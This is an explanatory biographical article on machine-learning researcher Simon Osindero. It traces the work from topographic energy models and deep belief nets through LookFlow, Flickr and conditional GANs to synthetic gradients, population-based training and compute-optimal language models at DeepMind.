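# Simon Osindero: from the Gatsby Unit and Geoffrey Hinton's lab to Google DeepMind

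## From physics at Cambridge to deep belief nets in Toronto

Simon Osindero is a machine-learning researcher who began in theoretical neuroscience. After a doctorate at University College London (UCL), Osindero worked in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, and the two of them and Yee Whye Teh wrote the 2006 paper that introduced deep belief nets. Osindero then spent some years in start-ups, co-founding the image-search company LookFlow, which Yahoo bought, before moving to Google DeepMind. The index ML Anthology lists 35 publications by Osindero between 2002 and 2026, all co-authored.

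A neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by weighted connections, and training it means adjusting the weights. The standard method, backpropagation, passes the output error backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. A generative model learns the pattern of its training data well enough to produce new examples like it. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, often using software tools, rather than only answering questions.

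### Education and the thesis

Osindero described their training in a 2015 interview with Kaptur, a site about photography and technology. At Cambridge they read natural sciences and finished with a master's in experimental and theoretical physics. In their last year they took David MacKay's course on information theory, which started their interest in Bayesian statistics and neural networks. Through MacKay they also heard of UCL's four-year neuroscience PhD, which accepted them although they had no background in neuroscience. The first year combined most of the courses of an undergraduate degree with short stays in different laboratories, including one with Hinton at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Hinton then moved to Toronto but continued to supervise Osindero remotely, and Peter Dayan also advised Osindero. *Learning Sparse Topographic Representations with Products of Student-t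 Distributions*, an early paper by Welling, Hinton and Osindero, fits this account, as it lists Toronto addresses for the first two and a Gatsby Unit address for Osindero.

Osindero's doctoral work was about the layout of the visual cortex. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to edges of a particular orientation in a particular part of the visual field. Neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar edges, so their preferences form a map across the cortical surface. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (Osindero, 2004) starts from the view that a good internal representation reflects the statistics of an animal's environment. On that view, a model trained only on natural images, with no data about brains, should develop units like those neurons and perhaps a similar map.

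The thesis used energy-based models. Such a model assigns every possible image x a number E(x), its energy, and gives the image a probability proportional to e^(−E(x)), so that low energy means a likely image. Osindero, Welling and Hinton (2005), in *Topographic Product Models Applied To Natural Scene Statistics*, which appeared in print the following year, gave the main model this energy:

E(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ log(1 + ½ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (Jⱼx)²)

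Each Jⱼ is a filter, a pattern of weights over the pixels, and Jⱼx measures how strongly the image matches it. The filters are arranged on a square grid, and a second layer of units pools their squared outputs. In the topographic version, the weights Wᵢⱼ are set so that each second-layer unit averages over a small neighbourhood, such as three filters by three, and training changes the filters but not these weights.

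The ordering comes from the logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. Suppose two filters each produce a squared output of 8 on the same image, and set α and the pooling weights to 1. If both filters feed one unit, the penalty is log(1 + 8), about 2.2. If they feed separate units, it is twice log(1 + 4), about 3.2. Filters that respond to the same images therefore incur a lower penalty as neighbours, and these are mostly filters with similar position, orientation and scale.

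After training on 25-by-25-pixel patches of natural photographs, the filters resembled the small striped patterns that the cortex's "simple cells" respond to most strongly. Neighbouring filters on the grid had similar locations, orientations and stripe widths, but their phase (where the light and dark bands fall) varied at random. Like maps of real cortex, the orientation map contained pinwheels, points around which the preferred orientation rotates. The second-layer units responded similarly when the phase shifted, as the cortex's "complex cells" do.

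It is less clear how much this explains about the brain. Osindero and colleagues built the grid and its neighbourhoods into the model, so it can account for what fills the map but not for why there is a map. They set aside the 5–10% of filters that did not fit the standard description, compared the shapes of the rest with recordings from macaques, and called the match reasonable and qualitative. The map of location had poor global order, which they attributed to the model's small size. They also acknowledged that their model owed much to "topographic ICA", an earlier method by Aapo Hyvärinen and co-workers. When there are as many filters as inputs, the two methods optimise the same quantity. The newer model's advantage was in handling more filters than inputs, which matters for the comparison with the brain because the visual cortex has many more neurons than the pathway that feeds it.

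### How a deep belief net learns

After his PhD, Osindero joined Hinton in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher. The problem there was how to train a belief net, a network of random variables in which hidden causes produce visible effects. In *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*, Hinton divided the problem into inference (working out the hidden causes from the visible data) and learning (adjusting the connections so that the net becomes more likely to generate that data). Learning depends on inference, which is very hard in a net with many densely connected hidden layers.

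The reason is explaining away. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) illustrates it with a house that jumps. Either an earthquake or a truck hitting the house could cause the jump, and each is rare, with odds of about e^(−10). The two causes are independent until someone sees the house jump. Then evidence for an earthquake removes most of the reason to suspect a truck, because the odds of both happening at once are only e^(−20). With the paper's numbers, one cause alone is at least 11,000 times as probable as both together. The observation therefore makes the hidden units, which represent the causes, depend on one another, and in a large net nobody can compute all those dependencies exactly.

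Hinton and colleagues removed the correlations between hidden causes with what they called a complementary prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hidden causes given the data is proportional to the prior (how probable the causes were beforehand) times the likelihood (how well they account for the data). The likelihood introduces the correlations. If the prior has exactly the opposite correlations, the two cancel, and one can infer each hidden cause separately. It is not obvious that such a prior exists, but they built one by stacking infinitely many layers above the first, all sharing the same weights. They showed that this infinite net defines the same distribution over data as a much simpler model, the restricted Boltzmann machine.

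A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a two-layer generative network of visible and hidden units, with connections only between the layers. When every unit is either 0 or 1, its energy is

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and aᵢ and bⱼ are biases. A joint state has probability e^(−E) divided by the sum of e^(−E) over all states. Hidden units have no connections among themselves, so given the visible units each one turns on independently, with probability σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The same formula, with the roles exchanged, gives the visible units from the hidden ones.

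To make a training example more probable, each weight should move in proportion to

⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ running freely

The first term is how often the two units are on together while the example is held on the visible layer. The second is how often they are on together after the network has updated its layers in turn until it reaches equilibrium. In the infinite net, summing over all the layers gives the same rule, because every product except the first and the last cancels.

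Waiting for equilibrium is slow. Contrastive divergence, a method Hinton had published in 2002, stops after a few rounds and uses whatever state the network has reached. For example, a network might have two visible units and one hidden unit, with both weights at 0.4 and no biases. Given the training example (1, 0), the hidden unit turns on with probability σ(0.4), about 0.60. If it does, each visible unit then turns on with probability 0.60. If both do, the reconstruction is (1, 1), and the hidden unit turns on again with probability σ(0.8), about 0.69. If it does, the product of the two units joined by the first weight is 1 both before and after the reconstruction, so that weight doesn't change. For the second weight, the product is 0 before and 1 after. The difference is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls from 0.4 to 0.3. When the hidden unit is on, the pixel that appeared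 in the reconstruction but not in the example now turns on with probability 0.57 instead of 0.60.

One such sample is noisy, but averaged over all the random choices, a single round gives gradients of +0.235 and −0.363 for the two weights. Listing all eight states gives the exact values, +0.235 and −0.364. Only tiny networks show agreement this close. In his thesis, Osindero had already warned that contrastive divergence is not guaranteed to converge, "although it always seems to", and that the conditions under which it finds good solutions were poorly understood.

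Contrastive divergence fails when applied directly to a deep network with different weights in each layer, because the network takes far too long to settle. The link with the infinite net gives a way round this. The first step is to train an RBM on the images, freeze its weights, and use them to convert every image into a pattern of hidden activity. Those patterns become the training data for a second RBM, and the process repeats for each further layer. Training a stack of RBMs this way produces a deep belief net, a generative network with many layers. Its top two layers keep their two-way connections and act as an associative memory, while the connections below them run downwards to generate an image.

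Hinton and colleagues proved that adding a layer in this way never lowers a bound on the log probability of the training data. The bound equals the log probability at the moment the lower weights are frozen, so the model cannot end up worse than it was at that point. However, the proof assumes full maximum-likelihood learning and is simplest for layers of equal size. In practice, they used contrastive divergence and unequal layers, and acknowledged that the shortcut "voids the guarantee".

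Greedy training also leaves the lower layers poorly matched to the upper ones, because the lower layers are trained first. The up-down algorithm corrects this in a final stage, giving each layer separate weights for recognition (upwards) and generation (downwards). On the way up, the recognition weights infer hidden states from a real image, and the algorithm adjusts the generative weights to reproduce each layer from the one above. The associative memory then runs for a few rounds. On the way down, the generative weights produce an image, and the algorithm adjusts the recognition weights to recover the hidden states behind it. Each downward pass starts near a real image, so the algorithm trains the recognition weights on patterns like those they will process in use.

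The authors share credit for this design. Hinton (2005) wrote that Teh first proposed the hybrid model. Osindero had ended the thesis by suggesting models that mix causal links with energy-based ones, which describes the architecture quite well. Osindero's Toronto web page also lists a 2005 paper with Hinton and Kejie Bao on "causally linked" random fields. The resemblance does not establish who came up with each idea.

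### The test on handwritten digits

The authors tested the method on MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their network had 784 pixel units, two hidden layers of 500 units and a top layer of 2,000, with ten label units attached to the top layer, and about 1.7 million weights. Greedy training on 44,000 of the training images took a few hours per layer and gave a 2.49% error rate on the test set. Fine-tuning reduced the error rate to 1.39%, and further training on all 60,000 images reduced it to 1.25%. The computing took about a week in total.

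The comparison that Hinton and colleagues stressed is the version of the task that gives a method no knowledge of image geometry, so that scrambling the pixels in a fixed way would make no difference:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep belief net | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 | 1.53% |
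| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 150, older error measure | 2.95% |
| Nearest neighbour, best version | 2.8% |

The lead over the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, is about fifteen images in ten thousand. This slim lead is probably real, because the network's error varied only between 1.12% and 1.31% during six more weeks of training. Methods that did use geometry performed much better. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, reached 0.95%, and another that also trained on artificially distorted images reached 0.4%. The abstract's statement that the model beat "the best discriminative learning algorithms" therefore holds only for the scrambled-pixel task.

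Unlike a classifier, the network could also generate images. With one label unit held on, its associative memory settled into a state, which a single downward pass turned into a picture of the digit. The paper described this as looking into the network's mind and said the word "mind" was "not intended to be metaphorical". The paper also acknowledged that the model treated pixel values as probabilities, which does not suit natural images, and had no systematic way to handle changes such as shifts in position. The model was small, with about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex.

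### What became of the method

Other groups took up the method within months. In December 2006, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues extended it from belief nets to ordinary multilayer networks and ran experiments on why it worked (*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*).

Layer-by-layer pretraining soon became unnecessary. Schmidhuber, who directs the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, dates this change to 2010, when its team showed that deep networks could learn without any unsupervised pretraining. A year later, the same team had a fast convolutional network running on graphics processors. As hardware improved and labelled data sets grew, most practitioners dropped the layer-by-layer stage and trained all the layers at once with backpropagation.

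Language models later also used pretraining on unlabelled data, first learning to predict text and then adapting to particular tasks. They share this order of stages with the 2006 method, but they contain no RBMs, and backpropagation trains all their layers together. Papernotes, a site of paper summaries, therefore overstates the link when it calls the method "the grandfather of every modern foundation-model pretrain-then-finetune pipeline". An argument in the paper's conclusion is a better candidate for what language models inherited. A label for one of ten digits carries only about three bits of information and the image carries far more, so a model that has to account for the whole input can learn many more parameters without overfitting.

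### The dispute over credit

Osindero told Kaptur that deep belief nets, along with research from the laboratories of Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others in a Canadian programme, were "largely responsible for igniting the interest in what people now call Deep Learning". Scaruffi (2018) likewise says in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that neural networks took off only in 2006, but credits Teh and Hinton and leaves out Osindero, the paper's second author.

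Jürgen Schmidhuber objects that the main idea was older. His 2015 survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, places the belief nets of 2006 after his own 1991 system, a deep stack of recurrent networks (networks with feedback loops, suited to sequences). That system also learned without labels, with each level finding a shorter description of what the level below had represented. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a response to a 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, Schmidhuber called the pretraining work since 2006 very similar in spirit to his 1991 system. He also faulted the review for omitting Alexey Ivakhnenko, whose learning algorithms for deep networks date from the 1960s. Schmidhuber has a point about citation, since the reference list of the 2006 paper contains neither his name nor Ivakhnenko's.

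After Schmidhuber attacked the citation for Hinton's 2019 Honda Prize, Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). Hinton conceded that early papers had missed previous inventors, and claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations. The quoted reply does not mention pretraining. LeCun complained more generally, in remarks to Analytics India Magazine, that Schmidhuber wants whoever has "the germ of an idea" to get credit for everything that comes after. Schmidhuber responded that the time stamps on publications settle such matters.

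Schmidhuber came first in stacked unsupervised learning in general, but that does not establish what revived the field. His own *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) supports Hinton's side on that question, because it traces the expression "deep learning" to around 2006 and to unsupervised pretraining. The complementary prior and its link to RBMs also have no counterpart in the 1991 system, which stacked predictors of sequences. The dispute has since sharpened. When Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a post that Ciavarella reproduced in *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*.

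Osindero had left academic research before most of this happened. A 2007 paper with Hinton on modelling image patches was their last for several years. From Toronto, Osindero went to Idilia, a Montreal start-up, to work on language processing. They told Kaptur that this was their first significant exposure to industrial software engineering.

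## LookFlow, Flickr and conditional generative adversarial nets

Idilia worked on the meaning of words. In November 2008 it was looking for a linguist to help maintain a very large "semantic knowledge base", a store of facts about words, things and the relations between them. Spencer's job advert, *English & General Linguistics* (2008), lists the tasks as extracting knowledge automatically from text, editing hierarchies of concepts, and improving how the software resolved ambiguous words. Osindero stayed in Montreal for about two years and, as they told Kaptur, also earned diplomas in photography and digital design there.

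Osindero then wanted to start a company. At a conference, Osindero ran into Bobby Jaros, a friend with similar goals, and the two founded LookFlow in San Francisco. domain-b's *Yahoo to acquire image-recognition startup LookFlow* (2013) dates the founding to 2009, and VentureBeat places the company in nearby Mountain View. Eric Willis, Clayton Mellina and Stacey Svetlichnaya completed the team.

### How LookFlow arranged images

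LookFlow let people browse a collection by similarity. A neural network learned a representation of each item, and a "customized non-linear embedding method (related to t-sne)" placed similar items near each other. Osindero told Kaptur that this also worked for text, social networks, consumer products and films, but that the photographs attracted Yahoo's interest.

Flickr, the photo-sharing site that Yahoo owned, later explained the first step when describing its own similarity search. A network that recognises objects turns the pixels of a photo into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on until the last list gives a probability for each label. By then the network has discarded almost everything except the label. A list from just before the end, called the feature vector, contains hundreds or thousands of numbers and still holds some information about composition and texture.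 Photos with similar content tend to have feature vectors that are close together, so the distance between two vectors measures how alike the photos are.

People can't browse a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the second step uses t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008, to flatten it into a two-dimensional map. t-SNE first gives every pair of items a similarity based on the distance between their vectors, high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant items. It then scatters the items over the map, calculates a second set of similarities from their distances there, and moves them in small steps until the second set matches the first as closely as possible. The penalty for a mismatch is heaviest when two similar items end up far apart, so the map keeps neighbourhoods together, but the distances between remote groups mean little.

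A flat map has much less room than the original space, so items that should be moderately far apart would crowd together. To counter this, t-SNE measures similarity differently in the two spaces. For the original vectors, it uses a bell curve, e^(−d²) in its simplest form, where d is distance. On the map, it uses the Student-t curve, 1/(1 + d²), which falls more slowly and gives the method the "t" in its name. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a pair with a similarity of 0.01 would sit about 2.1 units apart on a map that used the bell curve, but about 10 apart under the Student-t curve. The extra distance opens gaps between groups. Osindero did not tell Kaptur what LookFlow had customised. Standard t-SNE cannot place a new item without running the whole process again, which would be awkward for a collection that keeps growing.

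### The sale to Yahoo and the work at Flickr

Yahoo announced its purchase of LookFlow on 23 October 2013. In a farewell message reprinted in The Next Web's *Yahoo acquires image recognition startup LookFlow to improve discovery in Flickr* (2013), LookFlow promised that its product would appear in future versions of Flickr and that its team would help Yahoo build "a new deep learning group". Yahoo took on five engineers and did not disclose the price, according to the Associated Press's *Yahoo buys image-recognition startup for Flickr* (2013). VatorNews (2013) counted LookFlow as the 25th company Yahoo had bought under chief executive Marissa Mayer. Yahoo's spokesperson gave VatorNews no details of the new group. Osindero told Kaptur that LookFlow sold to Yahoo because Yahoo had rich data and LookFlow expected its methods to make a bigger difference there than elsewhere.

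Osindero's title at Flickr was "A.I. Architect". Most of the team's research served products, and the researchers turned successful ideas into production code themselves. The practical limits they met in doing so sometimes led to new research. They also put together VisionKit, a set of fully configured software packages that other Yahoo employees could download. Engineers could use it to build on the team's work without knowing much about computer vision or machine learning.

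*Dogwild!*, by Noel and Osindero, sped up training by extending Caffe, an open-source deep learning library from Berkeley, to train one network on several graphics processors and machines. At the time, training a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, took about two weeks on one processor. Processors that share weights usually have to coordinate their updates, but Noel and Osindero let each one read and change the weights whenever it was ready. They also let the connections between machines drop messages, and losing up to 10% of the data packets had no measurable effect on training. On MNIST, the handwritten digits from the deep belief net paper, training speed on small clusters rose in proportion to their size. The ImageNet results were preliminary because the machines could not load photographs fast enough to keep the processors busy and the software was too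 unstable for long runs.

It is hard to tell how much of LookFlow's own technology reached Flickr's users. The Next Platform's *The Yahoo Behind Fresh Deep Learning Approaches at Flickr* traces the site's tagging system to IQ Engines, another image-recognition company that Yahoo bought two months before LookFlow. Flickr's engineers used IQ Engines' code to tag an archive of about ten billion photos, and the article does not mention LookFlow. Flickr's later similarity search, which finds photos like one the user picks, is closer to LookFlow's idea. Flickr's announcement of the feature credits Svetlichnaya among others but does not name Osindero.

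Flickr launched automatic tags in May 2015, and some of them were offensive. CNN (2015) reported that the software had tagged a photo of a Black man "ape" and "animal", and concentration camp photos "sport" and "jungle gym". It had also tagged a white woman wearing face paint "ape" and "animal", so CNN inferred that skin colour played no part. Two photos cannot settle that, because the software could still have made the error more often with Black people. Flickr's spokesperson acknowledged the mistakes and said the company was working on a fix. Flickr also said the software would learn when users deleted wrong tags. Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* reported that Flickr had removed some of the words from the software's vocabulary. The concentration camp errors remained at the time of CNN's first report, but in December CNN's *Flickr labeled photos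 with racist and offensive tags* (2015) reported that Flickr had since fixed the problems. None of these reports names Osindero.

### The goals Osindero stated in 2015

Osindero gave Kaptur two long-term research goals: to help the field towards human-level AI, and to work out how the brain works. They had started LookFlow partly to reach a position with enough freedom and resources to pursue these questions without "too much concern for short-term successes or other folks' agendas". They also singled out five research directions as promising:

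- moving from supervised learning, which needs labelled examples, towards semi-supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards)
- designing curricula for learning, and taking ideas from developmental biology
- attention, which lets a model determine which parts of its input to analyse
- building in several types of memory, both short-term and long-term
- adding knowledge bases of facts and relations, through some kind of reasoning engine

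Osindero worked on the third of these at Flickr. *Recursive Recurrent Nets with Attention Modeling for OCR in the Wild* (Lee and Osindero, 2016) describes a system that reads words in photographs, such as those on street signs, without a dictionary. Its first part extracts features from the image, applying some layers repeatedly to make the network deeper without adding weights. A recurrent network then outputs one character at a time, having learned common letter sequences during training. Before each character, an attention step gives the image features positive weights that sum to one, with the largest weights on the features most relevant to the next character.

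The system beat the best earlier one by 9 percentage points on a set of words from Google Street View, and by 8.2 points on another standard set, ICDAR 2013. Most of the gain came from the repeated layers, which alone accounted for 7.2 and 6.7 points. The recurrent network and attention together added less than two points on each set.

### How a generative adversarial net works

Osindero's most influential paper from these years presented a conditional version of the generative adversarial net (GAN), a method for generating data. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates samples, and the other learns to distinguish them from real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method that June in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, comparing the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Mehdi Mirza, one of those colleagues and a researcher at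 the Université de Montréal, wrote the conditional GAN paper with Osindero that November.

The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs a probability D(x) that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following value and G to lower it:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real examples in the first term and over random inputs in the second. If D gives a real digit 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the value for that pair is log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33. If the generator improves until D can do no better than give both 0.5, the value falls to 2 log 0.5, about −1.39.

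Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best possible discriminator. For a given generator, that discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where the two densities measure how likely x is under the real data and under the generator. The output is 0.5 everywhere only if the two match exactly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real training alternates between small updates to D and small updates to G, and it can fail if G moves too far ahead of D, because the generator may then turn many different random inputs into the same image.

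Early in training, the generated images are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, and G gets almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. When D gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, this change makes the signal at D's final unit 99 times stronger.

A GAN produces an image in one pass through its generator, whereas a deep belief net needs many rounds of sampling. Backpropagation trains both of the GAN's networks, and training doesn't require inferring hidden causes. However, a GAN doesn't calculate the probability of an image, which makes the model hard to evaluate.

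### Adding a label

A plain GAN trained on digits produces digits, but the user cannot choose which. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks an extra input y, such as a class label. The formula changes only in that both networks now work given y:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x|y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z|y)))]

To request a 7, the user sets y to a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the place for 7 and 0 everywhere else. The generator also takes 100 random numbers. It passes the random numbers through 200 hidden units and the label through 1,000, joins the two in a layer of 1,200, and outputs the 784 pixels. New random numbers with the same label should give a different 7. The discriminator also processes the image and the label separately before combining them into one probability.

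In a conditional GAN, the generator has to use the label to fool the discriminator, as *Bidirectional Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out. Suppose the generator responds to the label 7 with a flawless 3. A plain GAN would not penalize this, since the data contain plenty of 3s, and if the generator made them as often as they occur there, the best discriminator would output 0.5. A conditional GAN compares the image with real images labeled 7. If the image is a thousand times less likely among those than among the generator's outputs for 7, the best discriminator outputs 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

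Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested adding a condition as an input to both networks, the first in a list of "straightforward extensions" at the end of their paper. Mirza and Osindero worked this out and tested it, and they thanked Goodfellow for helpful discussion.

### The results on digits and photo tags

To score a GAN on MNIST, researchers drew samples from it, placed a small bell curve around each one, and measured how much probability the combined curves gave to real test images. Higher is better:

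| Model | Score on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 225 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 |
| Deep belief net | 138 |
| Conditional GAN | 132 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 |

The conditional GAN scored far below the plain one, and slightly below the deep belief net that Osindero had helped to invent eight years earlier. Mirza and Osindero called the result a proof of concept and expected better tuning to close the gap. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that the measure varies a lot and works badly for data with many dimensions. It also does not test whether the method achieved its purpose of generating digits that match their labels. The evidence for that is a picture of generated digits, with one row per label and no count of errors.

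The second test reversed the roles, with a photo as the condition and a tag as the output. People tag the same photo differently, and a generative model can produce many answers for one input. Mirza and Osindero described each photo from a public Flickr collection with 4,096 features from an image-recognition network. A language model trained on Flickr tags, titles and descriptions turned each word into a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for related words. For each photo, the generator produced 100 such lists. The researchers found the 20 words closest to each list and kept the ten that came up most often overall.

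For a photo users had tagged "water" and "river", the results included "creek", "lake", "rocky" and "woods". Another, tagged "food", "raspberry", "delicious" and "homemade", got "cookie", "bread" and "cream", but also "chicken". The paper shows four such examples but no overall score, and calls its results "extremely preliminary".

### What came after

Later researchers conditioned the networks on other kinds of input. *Comparing Generative Adversarial Network Techniques for Image Creation and Modification* (2018) gives two examples from 2016. Reed and co-workers used text as the condition, which makes it possible to generate a picture from a description. Isola and co-workers used another image, which makes it possible to turn one kind of image into another, such as a sketch into a photograph.

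Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation. During training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to remove it. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. Generation is slower than a GAN's single pass, but training is more stable because it doesn't require keeping two networks in balance. Diffusion models also handle varied images better. Some newer systems instead generate an image piece by piece, much as a large language model generates text. Adversarial training is still used in supporting roles, for example to train the networks that compress images before diffusion begins.

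Most of these systems still take a condition, usually a written prompt. Genie, a later DeepMind model described in a paper Osindero co-wrote, generates video frames conditioned on a player's actions.

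## Training methods, language models and generated worlds at DeepMind

Osindero joined DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, in 2015 or 2016. They were still at Flickr when Kaptur interviewed them in 2015, and *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) gives a DeepMind address for all seven authors, with Osindero third. Their job titles are less certain. The Org's undated staff directory entry, *Simon Osindero*, lists director of research at DeepMind and principal research scientist at Google, but it also gives Osindero's location as Antarctica. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, February 2024) lists Osindero at Google DeepMind. The CSAuthors bibliography *Simon Osindero* includes further papers up to September 2025, several of them about groups of AI agents.

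### Synthetic gradients

In backpropagation, a layer of a network cannot update its weights until all the later layers have run and the error signal has travelled back through them. Deep belief nets avoided this delay by training one layer at a time and then freezing it. With synthetic gradients, all the layers can keep learning together because each one updates its weights using a prediction of its error signal.

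That signal is a gradient, δ, which measures how much the final error would change if the layer's output h changed slightly. A small extra network M takes h and immediately predicts the gradient, δ̂ = M(h). The layer then updates its weights θ without waiting:

θ ← θ − α δ̂ ∂h/∂θ

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. When the real gradient arrives, training adjusts M to reduce the squared difference between δ̂ and δ. If M predicts 0.3 and the real value is 0.5, the layer has already moved in the right direction, but only 60% as far as it should have. After the adjustment, M's next prediction for a similar output will be higher.

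If every layer has its own predictor, no layer needs the real gradient. Each predictor learns from the layer above, which passes its own predicted gradient back one step. Jaderberg and colleagues found that learning stayed stable even with many layers, although errors could easily build up when predictions train on other predictions.

In one test on MNIST, each layer of a four-layer network updated only 20% of the time, at random. With backpropagation, the first layer would have received an error signal less than 1% of the time (0.2³), because all three layers above it would have had to pass the signal down. With synthetic gradients, the network still reached an error rate of about 2%. When the predictors also received the correct label, the network trained well even when each layer had only a 5% chance of updating, though more slowly.

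The gains were clearer for recurrent networks. Their error signal has to pass back through earlier time steps, but training normally cuts it off after a few steps and treats everything beyond as zero. A synthetic gradient can replace that zero with an estimate. One task was to read a string of characters and repeat it a given number of times. With a cut-off of three steps, an ordinary network managed sequences of 5 steps. Synthetic gradients raised this to 33, and to 59 when the network also had to predict its own future synthetic gradients.

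*Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues, 2017), which lists Osindero as fourth author, proved that the method converges for networks whose layers only multiply and add. It also found that the method produces very different internal representations from backpropagation. The method never became a standard way to train large models, and DeepMind's own language models of 2021 and 2022 used ordinary backpropagation.

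### Population-based training

Training also depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the training process does not adjust. Researchers can try many settings at once and keep the best network, but this uses most of the computing on networks that perform poorly. They can also try settings one after another, learning from each run, but this takes much longer. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combined the two approaches. Osindero was the third of its twelve authors.

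The method trains a population of networks in parallel, each with its own settings, and regularly compares their performance. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of a random network in the top fifth. It then multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012, and continues training. Over many rounds, these changes produce a schedule of settings suited to each stage of training.

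A toy example from the paper shows why copying helps. Two workers each start with two numbers, both 0.9, and have to reduce them to zero. A worker's score is 1.2 minus the sum of the two squares, so it starts at −0.42. One worker's settings let it change only the first number, and the other's only the second, so on its own each gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the worker that is behind regularly copies the other's numbers and continues from them, both numbers shrink and the score reaches its maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain came from copying, and altering the settings added little.

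The comparison can use any measure of success, including ones that gradient-based training cannot optimise directly. For translation, the researchers used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. For GANs, they used the Inception score, which uses a separate classifier to rate the generated images.

| Task | Measure | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
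| DeepMind Lab, 3D tasks | Percentage of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, four games | Percentage of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, six small tasks | Percentage of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English to German | BLEU | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| GAN images | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The baseline in the game experiments was a random search with the same number of networks, so the gains did not come from extra computing. The gain in translation was small, but the baseline there had been extensively tuned by hand, and the method found a similar learning-rate schedule by itself. Populations of ten or fewer networks did worse because the networks soon became too alike.

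In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), Li, Dalibard and colleagues later built a version that makes no assumptions about the type of model, and used it to train WaveNet, which generates speech. The main drawback is that a population of 40 needs as much computing as 40 training runs. A lab can usually train its largest language model only once, so it has to choose the settings beforehand.

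### Gopher and Chinchilla

Training a language model involves choosing the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The same amount of computing can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Gopher, which DeepMind described in a 2021 paper co-written by Osindero, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that Gopher was far too large for the amount of computing used to train it. Osindero also co-wrote that paper, and was listed seventeenth of 22 authors.

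The usual advice came from a 2020 study by Kaplan and co-workers, which recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as many tokens when computing increased tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that part of the problem was the learning rate, which normally falls during training. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so results from partway through a run made short training look worse than it was.

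Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance in three ways:

- **Best run for each budget.** They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each. For every amount of computing, they then looked up which run had the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine amounts of computing and trained models of different sizes with each. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, so a plot of loss against size formed a valley, and they took its lowest point as the best size.
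- **A formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses from all these runs.

The fitted equation was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training.

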